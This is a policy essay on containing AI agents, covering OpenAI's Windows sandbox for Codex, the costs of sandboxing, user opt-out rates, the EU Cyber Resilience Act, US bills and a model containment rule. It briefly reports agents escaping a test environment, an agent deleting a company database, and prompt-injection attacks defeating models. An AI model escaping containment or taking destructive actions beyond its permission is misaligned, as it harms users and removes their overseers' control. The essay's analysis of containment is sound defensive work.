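macOS and Linux have tools that can confine an agent's commands. Windows has no close equivalent, and in September 2025 Codex still ran there without a sandbox. Its Windows users could either approve nearly every command, even one that only read a file, or give the agent full access to the machine. The OpenAI engineer David Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why the company rejected three existing Windows tools before building its own.

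AppContainer confines a program strongly, but the program's makers have to know in advance what it will need, and a coding agent runs whatever build tools, package installers and scripts the task calls for. Windows Sandbox opens a disposable virtual machine, so the agent would have worked apart from the developer's real project and tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include it. Integrity labels stop low-trust programs from changing higher-trust files. To let the agent edit a project, OpenAI would have had to label the whole project low-trust, which would have let every other low-trust program on the machine change it too.

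OpenAI's first prototype worked without administrator rights. It created a special identity for the sandbox that could write only to the project and any folders the user added. This worked well for files but poorly for the network. Setting up the Windows firewall generally requires administrator rights, so the prototype instead configured common tools to send their traffic to a dead address. Any program that ignored this setting could still connect, and plenty of harmless software would have done so by accident.

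In the final design, the agent's commands run under a separate Windows user account, and the firewall blocks that account's outgoing traffic. Setup now needs administrator rights. Windows normally keeps one user out of another's profile folder, so the new account also couldn't read many of the developer's files. The setup program has to grant read access folder by folder, and because this can be slow, OpenAI runs it in the background. OpenAI had published this design by June 2026, when InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* appeared.

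Wiesen gives no budget for the work. Cursor reports that it took three months to roll out sandboxing on macOS, Linux and Windows. If that had required five engineers at $20,000 a month each, it would have cost $300,000, which is 30 cents per user for a product with a million users and $60 per user for one with 5,000.

Later vendors can borrow much of this work. Anthropic released its sandbox software as open source and encouraged other developers to use it, although it relies on macOS and Linux features. The code editor Zed uses the same features and now sandboxes its agent's command line and web requests by default. On Windows, Zed's sandbox works only through a Microsoft system for running Linux inside Windows, and Zed warns that the protection there is weaker under some conditions. A small vendor can therefore come close to the large vendors' containment on macOS and Linux at fairly low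 cost. A law requiring equal protection on Windows would cost it much more, and some vendors might stop supporting Windows instead.

### Keeping the product working

A sandbox also creates new ways for a product to fail. Claude Cowork, for example, froze when its virtual machine didn't start. Anthropic fixed this by moving the agent's control loop outside the virtual machine, and considers the effect on security minimal because the agent's code still runs inside it.

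Anthropic also moved local connectors, the programs that link the agent to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine. Updates to the virtual machine had been breaking them, and some needed to reach things outside it, such as a database. The move made the connectors more reliable but left less of the system contained. They now run like any other program the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

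Companies complained that their security software couldn't monitor the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterward, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company whose rules require live monitoring might have to refuse the better-contained product.

This drawback applies more to virtual machines than to containment in general. Codex's sandbox runs commands as ordinary programs on the machine, where security software can still detect them. OpenAI (2026) describes how its security team combines alerts from that software with Codex's logs of user requests, approval decisions and blocked connections. The logs help the team tell an attack from an honest mistake.

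### When containment saves time

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut approval prompts by 84%. A developer who used to face 100 prompts would face 16, saving 14 minutes if each takes ten seconds.

Cursor found a smaller effect, with sandboxed agents stopping 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies counted slightly different things in different products, and both were promoting a new feature. Neither reported how much time users lost to tasks that the sandbox broke.

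Anthropic also measured the 84% figure when Claude Code still asked before most edits and commands. According to Anthropic, sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code now start in auto mode. Its checker wrongly blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, so a sandbox can remove far fewer interruptions. For these users, the case for a sandbox rests mostly on the protection it adds. A sandbox should still remove many interruptions in products that ask about every step.

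### Tasks that break

Network limits seem to cause the most trouble. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents most often ask to leave the sandbox because they need internet access. Sometimes the task fails. In *Cursor Puts itself in more restrictive Sandbox mode*, a December 2025 thread on the company's support forum, a user describes asking the agent to run the command-line tool for GitHub, a code-hosting site. The tool worked once, then failed until the user told the agent to turn off the sandbox. In early 2026, other forum users reported agents that could not run tests or move a file. By May, users were reporting a sandbox that would not start on a new version of macOS and another that could not look up web addresses.

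These threads show two kinds of problem, but not how common they are, because people go to support forums to complain. The first is a blocked connection to GitHub, which may be what the limit is meant to do, and every vendor that restricts the network will face it. The second is a sandbox that won't start, which engineers can repair. A mandate with a short deadline would cause more faults of this second kind, because vendors would have to switch on sandboxes they hadn't finished testing.

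OpenAI's own staff work under limits that they cannot remove. To make these limits easier to work with, the company allows access to the folders where developers usually work, approves expected websites in advance and lets some common harmless commands run outside the sandbox. Unfamiliar sites need approval. OpenAI also uses its logs to see how often the network limits block or interrupt someone and adjusts the limits in response, but it has not published the numbers. A freelance developer using the same agent has no security team to do this, so the vendor's starting list of folders and sites matters much more.

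### How many people switch it off?

The closest available evidence concerns approval prompts. The Decoder reports that in a February 2026 Anthropic study, new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had not stopped paying attention. They may also have been more confident than average from the start, since people who dislike working this way would probably have quit long before then.

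The security company UpGuard collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left public on GitHub. Its press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), makes the result sound broader than it was. SecurityBrief UK explains that one in five had let the agent delete files without asking. Each file lists permissions that a user had granted, so developers who never granted any are probably missing from the sample, and the share among all users is likely lower.

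Neither source measures how many people would turn off a sandbox. Users who are tired of prompts might keep it on, because it removes most of them. But Codex's "yolo" option removes both the prompts and the sandbox, so a user who only wanted to stop the prompts also loses the sandbox. Vendors can reduce opt-outs by making it just as easy to turn off the prompts alone.

### A benchmark from Europe

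The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives a rough idea of what compliance might cost. It sets security requirements, including secure default settings, for almost all hardware and software sold in the EU, and applies in full from December 2027. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) put the cost to manufacturers at up to €29 billion, about 2% of the market's turnover of €1,485 billion. It estimated that the law would save businesses €180 billion to €290 billion a year in losses from security incidents.

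The cost estimate rests on simple assumptions. The Commission counted about 615,000 manufacturers and gave each of them one product that cost €140,000 to develop. For a company starting from nothing, it assumed the following extra costs per product:

- €42,700 for secure development, or 30.5% of the development cost
- €18,400 for testing the product against the rules
- €12,600 for documents, declarations and reports

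That comes to €73,700. The market-wide total is lower than this figure suggests because the Commission assumed that half of manufacturers already developed their products securely and many already tested them. The Commission could not separate one-off costs from yearly ones.

The estimate of the benefits is much less reliable. The Commission took a German trade association's survey estimate of about €220 billion in yearly damage to German companies and scaled it up to the whole EU. The German total included €30.5 billion for patent infringement and €22.7 billion for sales lost to counterfeits, and better software would prevent little of either. The Commission also assumed that half of all manufacturers would each cut their serious vulnerabilities by 66%, as Microsoft once had. Incidents would then fall by a third if every incident exploits a vulnerability, and by a fifth if 62% do.

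The *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022), from the European Commission's internal reviewers, called the draft's analysis of costs and benefits "incomplete" and questioned the reliability of its figures, especially any from a single source such as a trade association. The draft estimated savings of €293.8 billion a year. The final version gave a range with roughly that figure at the top.

For agents, the cost estimates for the Cyber Resilience Act are more useful than the benefit estimates, but they are probably too high for a rule that covers only containment, because the Act also requires vendors to supply security updates, handle reports of flaws and document their products. A vendor that already does these things would pay only the added cost of containment.

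### Large vendors, start-ups and volunteers

A fixed cost weighs most heavily on products with few users. The table spreads the Commission's €73,700 over products of different sizes.

| Users | Cost per user |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | €0.07 |
| 100,000 | €0.74 |
| 10,000 | €7.37 |
| 1,000 | €73.70 |

The vendor pays first, and customers pay later if it can raise its prices, as the Commission expected some vendors to do. A large vendor wouldn't need to raise them noticeably. A start-up with 1,000 customers would have to charge each of them €74 more or find the money elsewhere, while competing with a rival whose cost is seven cents per customer. Volunteers who give their software away have no price to raise, so unless the law exempts them, they must spend their own time complying or stop publishing. Taxpayers also pay for enforcement, which the Commission's draft estimated at €7.7 billion for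 the Cyber Resilience Act.

Small companies are also less prepared. The *SME CRA Survey Report* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers 194 companies with fewer than 250 employees. Of these, 47% expected difficulty building security into their products and switching it on by default, and only 11% expected none. Among companies with fewer than ten employees, 57% had nobody responsible for cybersecurity, whereas 93% of those with 50 or more had someone on staff. The most common worries were documentation and proof of compliance. The companies volunteered for the survey, so ENISA thinks small companies in general may be even less ready.

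In 2022, however, small companies had told the Commission that they generally favoured the same rules for everyone and did not expect to be at a disadvantage. A company can find a rule difficult and still prefer it to losing sales to a careless competitor. The 2022 answers also came before anyone had to comply. A trusted minimum standard may help small vendors more than famous ones, because buyers have less reason to take a small vendor's word that its sandbox works.

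If some small vendors leave the market anyway, users lose products they preferred, and the remaining vendors have less reason to improve. No compliance estimate includes that loss. A network limit could harm competition more directly, because whoever writes the default list of approved sites decides which outside services work without an extra click. A vendor could approve its own cloud storage but not a rival's. Anderson and Moore saw older platforms similarly add security late and use it to lock customers in.

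### How many opt-outs are too many?

The four-number model can show when a mandate stops being worthwhile. It gave containment a yearly benefit of $30 per user and friction of $12, for a net gain of $18. Now add a fixed cost of $4 per user for engineering and compliance. The vendor pays it for everyone, including users who turn containment off. If a share *o* of users opts out, the net gain per user is

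18 × (1 − *o*) − 4

| Share opting out | Net gain per user |
|---|---|
| None | $14.00 |
| 25% | $9.50 |
| 50% | $5.00 |
| 78% | About $0 |
| 90% | −$2.20 |

With these invented numbers, a mandate would be worth more than it cost as long as fewer than 78% of users opted out. If saved prompts reduced the friction from $12 to $4, that break-even point would rise to about 85%.

But the formula holds only if the users who opt out are typical, and they may not be. Suppose one user in five runs the agent unattended with access to everything, and containment prevents $90 of harm a year for each of them and $15 for each of the others. The average is still $30. If a random fifth of users opts out, the net gain is $10.40 per user. If the riskiest fifth opts out, containment prevents $15 of harm for each remaining user and costs $12 in friction. That gain averages $2.40 across all users, which is less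 than the $4 fixed cost, so the mandate loses $1.60 per user even though 80% of them kept the default.

There is some reason to fear this pattern, because people who give an agent long tasks and wide access run into its limits most often and have the most to lose when it goes wrong. Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve everything about twice as often as new ones is consistent with this concern, although experienced users are not necessarily the ones at greatest risk.

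Opting out can also improve the result. Suppose instead that everyone gets the same $30 benefit, but friction is $40 for one user in five and $5 for the rest, so it still averages $12. The users with high friction are better off without containment, and when they opt out, the net gain rises from $14 to $16. A regulator who knew only that 20% of users had opted out could not tell this success from the earlier failure. The regulator would also need to know what access those users had given their agents, which vendors could find out from their own records.

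For a small product, the fixed cost matters as much as the opt-outs. If a start-up had to bear the Commission's full €73,700 in one year, and a euro were worth about a dollar, it would need roughly 4,100 users for a gain of $18 each to cover the cost, even if nobody opted out. If the cost were spread over four years, it would need only about 1,000. A vendor that adapted Anthropic's free sandbox could need even fewer, as long as legally required paperwork did not use up the savings.

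## Do current and proposed rules already require it?

Neither EU law nor US federal law yet requires vendors to ship agents with containment switched on. The EU will come closest on 11 December 2027, when most software sold there will need a secure default configuration. That rule doesn't mention agents or sandboxes, so whether it requires containment for agents depends on how vendors and regulators interpret it. The two US bills aimed most directly at agents mainly cover keeping track of them and giving them access to online accounts.

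| Measure | Whom it binds | What it does about defaults | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and devices sold in the EU | Requires a secure default configuration | Law, but this duty starts on 11 December 2027 |
| Six-agency guidance | Nobody | Recommends fail-safe defaults and containment | Published in spring 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and some contractors | Nothing directly | Introduced in the House in September 2026 |
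| AI AGENT Act | Large online platforms and the agents that use them | Agents act within a scope the user authorises | In a Senate committee in July 2026 |
| "Kill switch" bill | Makers of the most powerful models | Nothing | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |

### What "secure by default" could mean for an agent

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires software to "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration" and to let users reset it to its original state. A vendor can agree on different settings with a business customer only if the product is tailor-made, so an ordinary business subscription would not qualify.

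The Act doesn't define "secure", but some of its other requirements resemble containment. Makers must limit the ways an attacker could get into a product and reduce the impact of incidents. They must also protect data, programs and settings from changes the user has not authorised. This last requirement would cover a downloaded project that secretly alters an agent's settings. It might also cover an agent that deletes family photos while fixing an invoice page. The vendor could argue that the user authorised the deletion by running the agent with the user's own permissions. A regulator could answer that someone who asks for a bug fix has not authorised everything their account can do.

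Outsiders get less explicit protection. Makers must minimise the harm their products do to the availability of other people's services, which would cover an agent that floods a website with requests. A fraudulent email from a hijacked mailbox doesn't make any service unavailable, so its recipient would have to rely on the more general requirements.

A product's maker must assess its risks to determine how these requirements apply, and must give written reasons if any do not. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of official guidance from July, explains that makers cannot base the assessment on their own tolerance for risk, their commercial strategy or cost. A vendor therefore could not justify leaving containment off by default because a competitor's product is smoother to use. The summary also says that makers may have to change what a product does if they can't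 reduce a risk enough by other means.

A vendor could still argue that approval prompts or a second model make the default secure, because the Act doesn't prescribe a technology. The evidence that users approve nearly every prompt weakens that argument but doesn't rule it out. A European standard might settle the question, since regulators presume that a product complies if it follows an officially recognised standard covering the requirement.

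Most makers will assess their own compliance, but the Act sets stricter procedures for products it lists as "important", which include browsers but not coding agents. An AI browser such as Comet would therefore probably face closer checks than a coding agent that can read most of a laptop's disk.

The Act also lets users loosen the default and doesn't require vendors to make this difficult. It even requires an easy way to turn off automatic security updates. Vendors must explain how changes to a product can affect the security of data, so the instructions for an option like Codex's "yolo" would probably need a warning.

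Regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Inspectors can obtain products under a cover identity, so they could install an agent as an ordinary customer would and check what it can access.

The Act also bars member states from adding their own cybersecurity requirements to the sale of products that comply with it. Germany, for example, probably could not pass its own containment mandate for installed agents, so supporters would have to persuade the EU as a whole. National governments can still set stricter requirements for the software they buy.

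### Installed, cloud and open-source agents

A coding agent that runs on a laptop falls within the Act because the user installs it. The Act can also cover the servers behind the agent if its maker is responsible for their design and the agent needs them to perform one of its functions. The Anthropic service that runs the model for Claude Code probably meets both conditions. If Cursor relies on a model that another company developed independently, the Act probably covers Cursor's application but not the other company's service.

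The European Union's Act normally doesn't cover software that runs only on the vendor's servers, according to Orrick. But if a mobile app needs its maker's online service to work, the Act covers that service too. The Act could therefore cover a cloud agent when someone uses it through an installed app, but not when they open the same agent on a website. This distinction has little to do with risk, because an agent with access to a mailbox can send the same wrong email either way.

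Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires medium-sized and large cloud providers to manage risks to their networks and systems. This duty concerns the security of the provider's service more than the access a customer gives an agent. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the July guidance does not resolve the overlap between the two laws for cloud services that support installed products.

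Open-source agents fall within the Act only if someone supplies them commercially. Orrick explains that an individual who gives software away is generally outside it, even if they add a donation link. Charging for the software, or using it to make money from other products, can subject the supplier to the Act's full duties. An organisation that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use has lighter duties, and regulators cannot fine it for breaking them.

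How the rules treat OpenClaw would therefore depend on who publishes it and how they make money. If a volunteer gave it away and a company sold a product built on it, the company would have to secure its whole product, including the free parts, while the volunteer could leave the sandbox off by default. People who downloaded the volunteer's version would get no containment by default, even though that version might need it more.

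### Deadlines and older versions

The July guidance changed none of the Act's duties or dates, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu. One duty has applied since 11 September 2026. Makers must notify the authorities of flaws that attackers are exploiting and of severe security incidents, even for products already on sale. These reports could improve information about hijacked agents, but it is less clear whether a maker would have to report an agent that simply misread an instruction and deleted a database.

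The duty to ship a secure default will apply to products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 only if the maker substantially modifies them after that date. An update counts as a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose, significantly alters its security risks or affects its compliance with the Act. Giving a coding agent control of the user's browser would probably count.

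Agents change so often that few vendors could avoid a substantial modification for long. But Orrick adds that modifying an older product doesn't oblige its maker to make the whole product comply. A vendor that added browser control in 2028 might have to secure that feature but could argue that it can keep the agent's other old defaults.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act adds little for most agents. Its main security requirements for products apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a category based largely on a system's purpose. An agent that screens job applicants would usually qualify, but a general coding agent would not, even if it could access the whole disk.

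The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if its maker demonstrates this in an official declaration. The AI Act also covers systems that run entirely in the cloud, so it would apply to a web-based recruiting agent that the Cyber Resilience Act might miss. It places separate duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, but those duties don't set the defaults of products built on the models.

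### What six security agencies ask of vendors

The guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain contains more advice for vendors than its publicity suggests. Three of its four parts on good practice, those on developing, deploying and operating agents, list vendors among their main readers. In publicising the guidance, its two American co-authors focused on other organisations. The NSA (2026) encouraged organisations that use agents to adopt the advice, and CISA (2026) presented it as help for organisations facing the risks of agents.

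The part on development advises developers and vendors to build in "fail-safe defaults and containment mechanisms" that limit the damage from unexpected behaviour. This comes close to recommending default containment, but a vendor could follow the wording by building in a sandbox that is off by default.

A later passage headed "Secure by default" instead recommends that agents stop and consult a person when they are uncertain. This safeguard works only if the agent notices a problem, which it rarely did in Anthropic's exercise with the cloud credentials.

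The agencies also recommend isolating agents, restricting them to approved tools and giving them the least access that a task requires. They suggest human approval for actions where a mistake would be serious, such as deleting critical records or opening outgoing network connections. For a coding agent that often downloads packages, a list of permitted sites would work better than approving each connection.

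Much of this advice addresses vendors and operators together without dividing the work between them. If a small business buys an agent, the vendor may expect the customer to isolate it, while the customer assumes the vendor already has. The guidance has no legal force, so it doesn't require either of them to act.

The British government's code of practice on AI security is also voluntary. The six agencies refer readers to it and to a European technical standard that sets baseline requirements for AI systems. New Business, a British business site, published advice recommending the same standard, along with minimum access and secure defaults. Britain's law on default passwords applies to makers of connected devices, so it doesn't cover an agent that someone downloads.

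### American consumer law and NIST

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against some unsafe defaults. In 2016 the router maker ASUS settled FTC charges over its products' security, including a file-sharing feature whose default settings gave anyone on the internet access to a customer's storage drive. The FTC could bring a similar case against an agent vendor, but to call a practice unfair it must show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. A vendor with an optional sandbox would argue that customers could have avoided the harm by turning it on. That defence is weaker if the vendor hid the setting, and it does not help if the person harmed never used the product.

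The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards but generally can't force companies to follow them. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments on securing AI agents, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards. Any resulting standards could influence what courts and large buyers consider reasonable, but vendors could ignore them unless a law or contract required compliance.

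### The Stop Rogue AI Act

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican), would give NIST a year to publish standards for organisations that deploy agents, according to Sabin (2026) in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. The standards would cover how to check agents' security and actions, keep tamper-proof logs and maintain an inventory of every agent in use.

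The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Under the bill, CISA would work to make federal civilian agencies apply them, and companies bidding for new federal contracts would face pressure to do the same. The bill therefore focuses on organisations that deploy agents rather than on the vendors that supply them.

Gottheimer compared the bill to requiring licence plates and driving licences, in remarks reported by IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). A licence plate helps the police find the driver after a crash but doesn't make the car safer, and the bill likewise leaves out requirements that would make agents safer. Gottheimer also wants organisations to be able to cut off an agent's access as soon as something looks wrong, but that may be too late to prevent damage, since the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

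The bill could still change defaults indirectly. If NIST recommended sandboxes, contractors might demand them from vendors, who might then find it easier to ship one sandboxed version to everybody. Several companies and trade groups, including the security company Palo Alto Networks, support the bill, but Sabin noted in September that other AI bills had not made much progress. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

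### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill on consumer agents in June and introduced it on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, reported that the bill was then before the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill has the same January deadline.

The June text of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) applies to online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. These platforms would have to let people use outside agents to shop, post or manage their accounts. An agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before using the platforms' new connections. The draft counts someone who runs an agent only for themselves as a provider, so an OpenClaw hobbyist might have to register.

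Every such agent would have to work within a limited scope that the user had expressly authorised and could revoke. This would limit the agent's permissions on connected accounts, but the draft doesn't require the initial scope to be narrow, so a user could authorise an agent to manage everything on the first day. The FTC could set tighter terms for particular commercial uses, such as a smaller scope for agents that handle money.

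Providers would have duties of care and record-keeping that contracts could not waive, and would also have to protect users' data and avoid reasonably foreseeable harm to users. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. This would give vendors a strong reason to contain their agents, but mainly to protect users.

The bill could also increase risk by giving more agents access to more accounts. Davis Wright Tremaine asks how much this access might increase opportunities to attack platforms. Platforms could impose reasonable security standards, but they would have to tell the FTC whenever they refused access under those standards, and the provider could appeal. The bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and visit a site as if they were the user, or a coding agent's access to files on a laptop.

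### Bills about the most powerful models

A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responds to the same incidents but addresses different risks. It would require a "kill switch" for the most powerful AI models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a company without the switch could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order could face up to $20 million a day.

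A kill switch might stop a dangerous model that had escaped its developer's control. It would be far too broad a response to a coding agent that deletes one company's database, because shutting down the model would cut off everyone else who uses it.

Warner's separate Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing of advanced models before release. That requirement is more relevant to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. A vendor could comply with both bills and still sell an agent that starts with access to everything its user can reach.

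### What the rules leave to vendors

No EU or US federal rule now in force specifies which files, network destinations, credentials or connected accounts an agent may reach when someone first opens it. European regulators could eventually read some of those limits into the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to ship secure defaults. The Act gives them less basis for requiring vendors to make containment hard to turn off, because that duty covers only the settings a product ships with.

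Vendors also have no specific duty to publish how many users remove containment. Without that figure, a regulator could confirm that an agent shipped with a sandbox but not whether most people still used it a month later.

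## How would a containment mandate have to be written?

A containment mandate would work best if it specified what an agent can reach at first launch and left the technique to the vendor. It would also have to govern how users loosen the limits, because a vendor can ship the required default and then persuade customers to turn it off. Even a carefully drafted rule would do little to contain an assistant whose owner wants it to send email, or free software with no company behind it.

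### Techniques, outcomes or plans

Rules can command means or ends, and they can target one cause of a problem or the problem as a whole. The American law professor Coglianese uses these two distinctions to separate four kinds of regulation. For agents, they might look like this:

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Run every command in a virtual machine |
| Performance-based | The agent cannot read files the user has not selected |
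| Management-based | Write a plan for containing the agent, and follow it |
| General duty | Pay for the harm the agent causes |

A prescriptive rule is the easiest kind to follow and check, which matters to a start-up without a security team, but it also goes out of date fastest. If a law had required virtual machines in 2025, Codex's Windows sandbox, which relies on a separate user account and a firewall, would have been illegal however well it worked. Laws that name no technique can also go out of date. The EU adopted its AI Act before agents were widely used, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act faces significant obstacles in dealing with agents.

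Management-based rules depend less on technology. American banks, for example, must have a written security programme and procedures for assessing risk. Moore's *The Economics of Cybersecurity* notes that regulators find such rules easier to verify, but calls security driven by compliance "at best a qualified failure". An agent vendor could write an excellent plan and still ship its agent with the sandbox switched off.

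Performance-based rules let companies find the cheapest way to comply, but a company can pass the required test without achieving the rule's purpose. Coglianese's essay *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) gives two examples. Volkswagen evaded American emissions limits for seven years. Early child-resistant medicine bottles passed their test, but adults found them so hard to open that many left the caps off, which increased the risk of poisoning. Similarly, a sandbox could pass its test but make ordinary work so frustrating that users turn it off.

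Much therefore depends on what the rule measures. If it required that fewer than 1% of prompt-injection attacks succeed, the Claude models that Trajectory Labs tested would have passed without any containment, yet a new attack defeated one of them less than three weeks later.

A more reliable test measures what the agent's software would let the model reach. An inspector can replace the model with a simple script that tries to read a planted key, write outside the project and contact an unlisted address. A working sandbox blocks the script, and the vendor can't pass just because its model is well behaved.

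In practice this comes close to requiring a sandbox. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, quotes an American court's remark that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring headlights. The vendor would still choose which kind of sandbox to build, and could replace it with a better one later.

### One rule or tiers

Tiers based on an agent's access would match the danger more closely than a single rule. An agent that works only on copies the user uploads might need only a clear notice. One that runs commands on the user's machine would need file and network limits, and one that can send, spend or delete through someone's accounts would need permission limits as well. A single rule would avoid arguments about categories, but it would impose the same duties on an agent that summarises uploaded documents as on one with a bank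 login, and its fixed costs would burden small products most.

A tiered mandate would have to account for agents that move between tiers. Many agents support the Model Context Protocol, so a user can give a document reader access to a mailbox by adding one connection. Each agent's tier would have to depend on what it is connected to, and the duties would have to change whenever the user connects something new. Otherwise, vendors could sell a harmless product in the lowest tier and offer everything dangerous as an add-on.

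### How hard should it be to switch off?

An easy opt-out is the kindest option for users whose work a sandbox keeps interrupting. The best evidence against it comes from banking, where the law set a default that banks wanted customers to leave.

Since 2010, American banks have been allowed to charge overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases only if the customer agrees to the service. Regulators hoped people would stick with the default, as they do with retirement savings plans. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes how the default failed to hold. Banks had plenty to lose, having earned an estimated $20 billion from these fees in 2009. A typical $27 fee on a $20 overdraft lasting a week amounted to an annual interest rate of more than 7,000%.

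Banks sent customers prepaid reply cards, phoned those who often overdrew, and posted staff beside cash machines. Some blocked access to online banking until the customer clicked yes or no. In one survey, almost half of the people who had left the default said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Banks that pushed less hard kept more customers in the default. But the people regulators most wanted to protect were the most likely to leave. At one large bank, 53% of customers who had overdrawn ten or more times a year left within a few months, compared with 21% of those who had overdrawn fewer than four times.

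Willis concludes that a legal default fails when a motivated company opposes it, the company has access to the customer, the choice is confusing, and customers are unsure what they want. The last three conditions apply well to agents. Vendors can communicate with customers through the agent all day, and few people could say which web addresses their agent should be able to reach.

Vendors have a weaker motive to get users to turn containment off, because they collect no fee when users do, and some vendors already turn it on by default without a law requiring it. Still, a vendor that worries its product feels slower than a rival's might encourage users to opt out with a button offering "full speed". A vendor that charges by usage also earns more from an agent that never stops to ask for permission.

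A drafter could ban such tactics, but this would have drawbacks. Willis suggests making companies offer the same terms to people who keep the default. For agents, this would mean vendors couldn't offer discounts or extra features to users who switch limits off, but it would work only for features that don't need the wider access. Limits on the advertising itself would probably conflict with the US Constitution's protection of commercial speech. Requiring fees, classes or long forms to opt out would deter some people who would be better off doing so, and penalise everyone who goes ahead.

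A deliberate opt-out that expires is more promising. If a developer runs 30 tasks a month and one needs access to the whole disk, a permanent opt-out leaves all 30 uncontained, while an opt-out that expires when the task ends leaves only that task uncontained. The opt-out should not expire much before then, because the developer would have to be asked again during the task. Willis expects people to click through repeated requests without thinking, and the approval figures for Claude Code suggest the same.

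Letting only administrators turn off containment makes sense in a company, where the employee who wants it off to work faster is often not the person who would have to explain a leak to customers. It does little for freelancers, who fill both roles. A mandate could therefore let individuals opt out temporarily and require vendors to let employers block employees from opting out.

### Who checks?

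Self-declaration is cheap and quick, but buyers have little reason to believe it. In *The AI escape is a red herring*, Whiteley (2026) argues that the real problem exposed by OpenAI's escaped agents is the inability to tell a good sandbox from a bad one.

Outside testing should help with that, provided the tests are good and the tester has no reason to please the vendor. Moore mentions card readers certified as "tamper-proof" that researchers defeated with paper clips. Frequent updates make agents harder to certify. If a laboratory takes three months to approve a version and the vendor releases a new one every three weeks, the vendor will have released four more versions by the time the certificate arrives. For this reason, Vogel (2026), who heads EqualAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI governance, argues in *EqualAI CEO* that independent testing of personal assistants should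 be continuous.

Inspecting a product only after an incident costs least, but it comes too late to prevent the damage, and many incidents stay hidden for months. Vogel cites a public record, launched by the security company Manifold in October 2026, that listed 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59.

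The script test allows a compromise. Vendors could run it automatically on every release and file the results, while a regulator repeats it on a sample. Inspectors should get their copies as ordinary customers do, because a vendor could send stricter settings to accounts that look official. Volkswagen did something similar with software in its cars that detected emissions tests.

The Mercatus Center advises regulators to consider large penalties where evasion is likely. Suppose a vendor gains $1 million a year from ignoring the rule and inspectors test one product in 20. The fine would have to exceed $20 million to make evasion unprofitable on average. A start-up could not pay that, so for small companies frequent checks matter more than big fines.

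### A model rule

The following text is an illustration, written to show where the wording matters. No legislature is considering it.

A containment mandate would require a business that supplies an AI agent to ship it so that, from first launch, the agent can reach only the files, network addresses, credentials and account functions the user has granted. Software outside the AI model would have to enforce these limits. The user could deliberately loosen each limit separately, and each change would expire when the task ends. Neither the agent nor anything it reads could be allowed to loosen a limit. The supplier could not charge users more for keeping the limits, withhold features that work within them, or ask again after a user has declined to loosen them. It would also have to publish what the limits cover, test every release against them, and report each year how many users loosen each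 one.

### Five products put to the test

A *coding agent on a laptop* fits this rule best. Claude Code with its sandbox off would fail at first launch, even in auto mode, because clause 2 rules out relying on a second model's judgment. Codex would meet the requirements for writing files and for its commands' network access. It might fail on reading, since its Windows setup program gives the sandbox read access to the developer's folders in the background.

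"Granted" is too weak, because a vendor could argue that anyone who starts a program under their own login has granted it everything the login can reach. Replacing it with "selected for the agent" would rule out that argument. "Files" is too broad, because a coding agent has to read compilers and shared code libraries all over the disk before it can run anything. Replacing it with "the user's own files" would let the agent read those tools and libraries while still protecting the tax returns.

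A *browser agent* has to open pages that nobody can list in advance. Under clause 1, its vendor could ask users for permission to open each site, but they would soon stop reading the requests. The vendor could instead ask once for the whole web, which would protect nobody. Much of the danger lies in sites where the user is signed in. Replacing "network addresses" with "signed-in sites" in the clause would let the agent read public pages freely but require permission to open the user's bank account.

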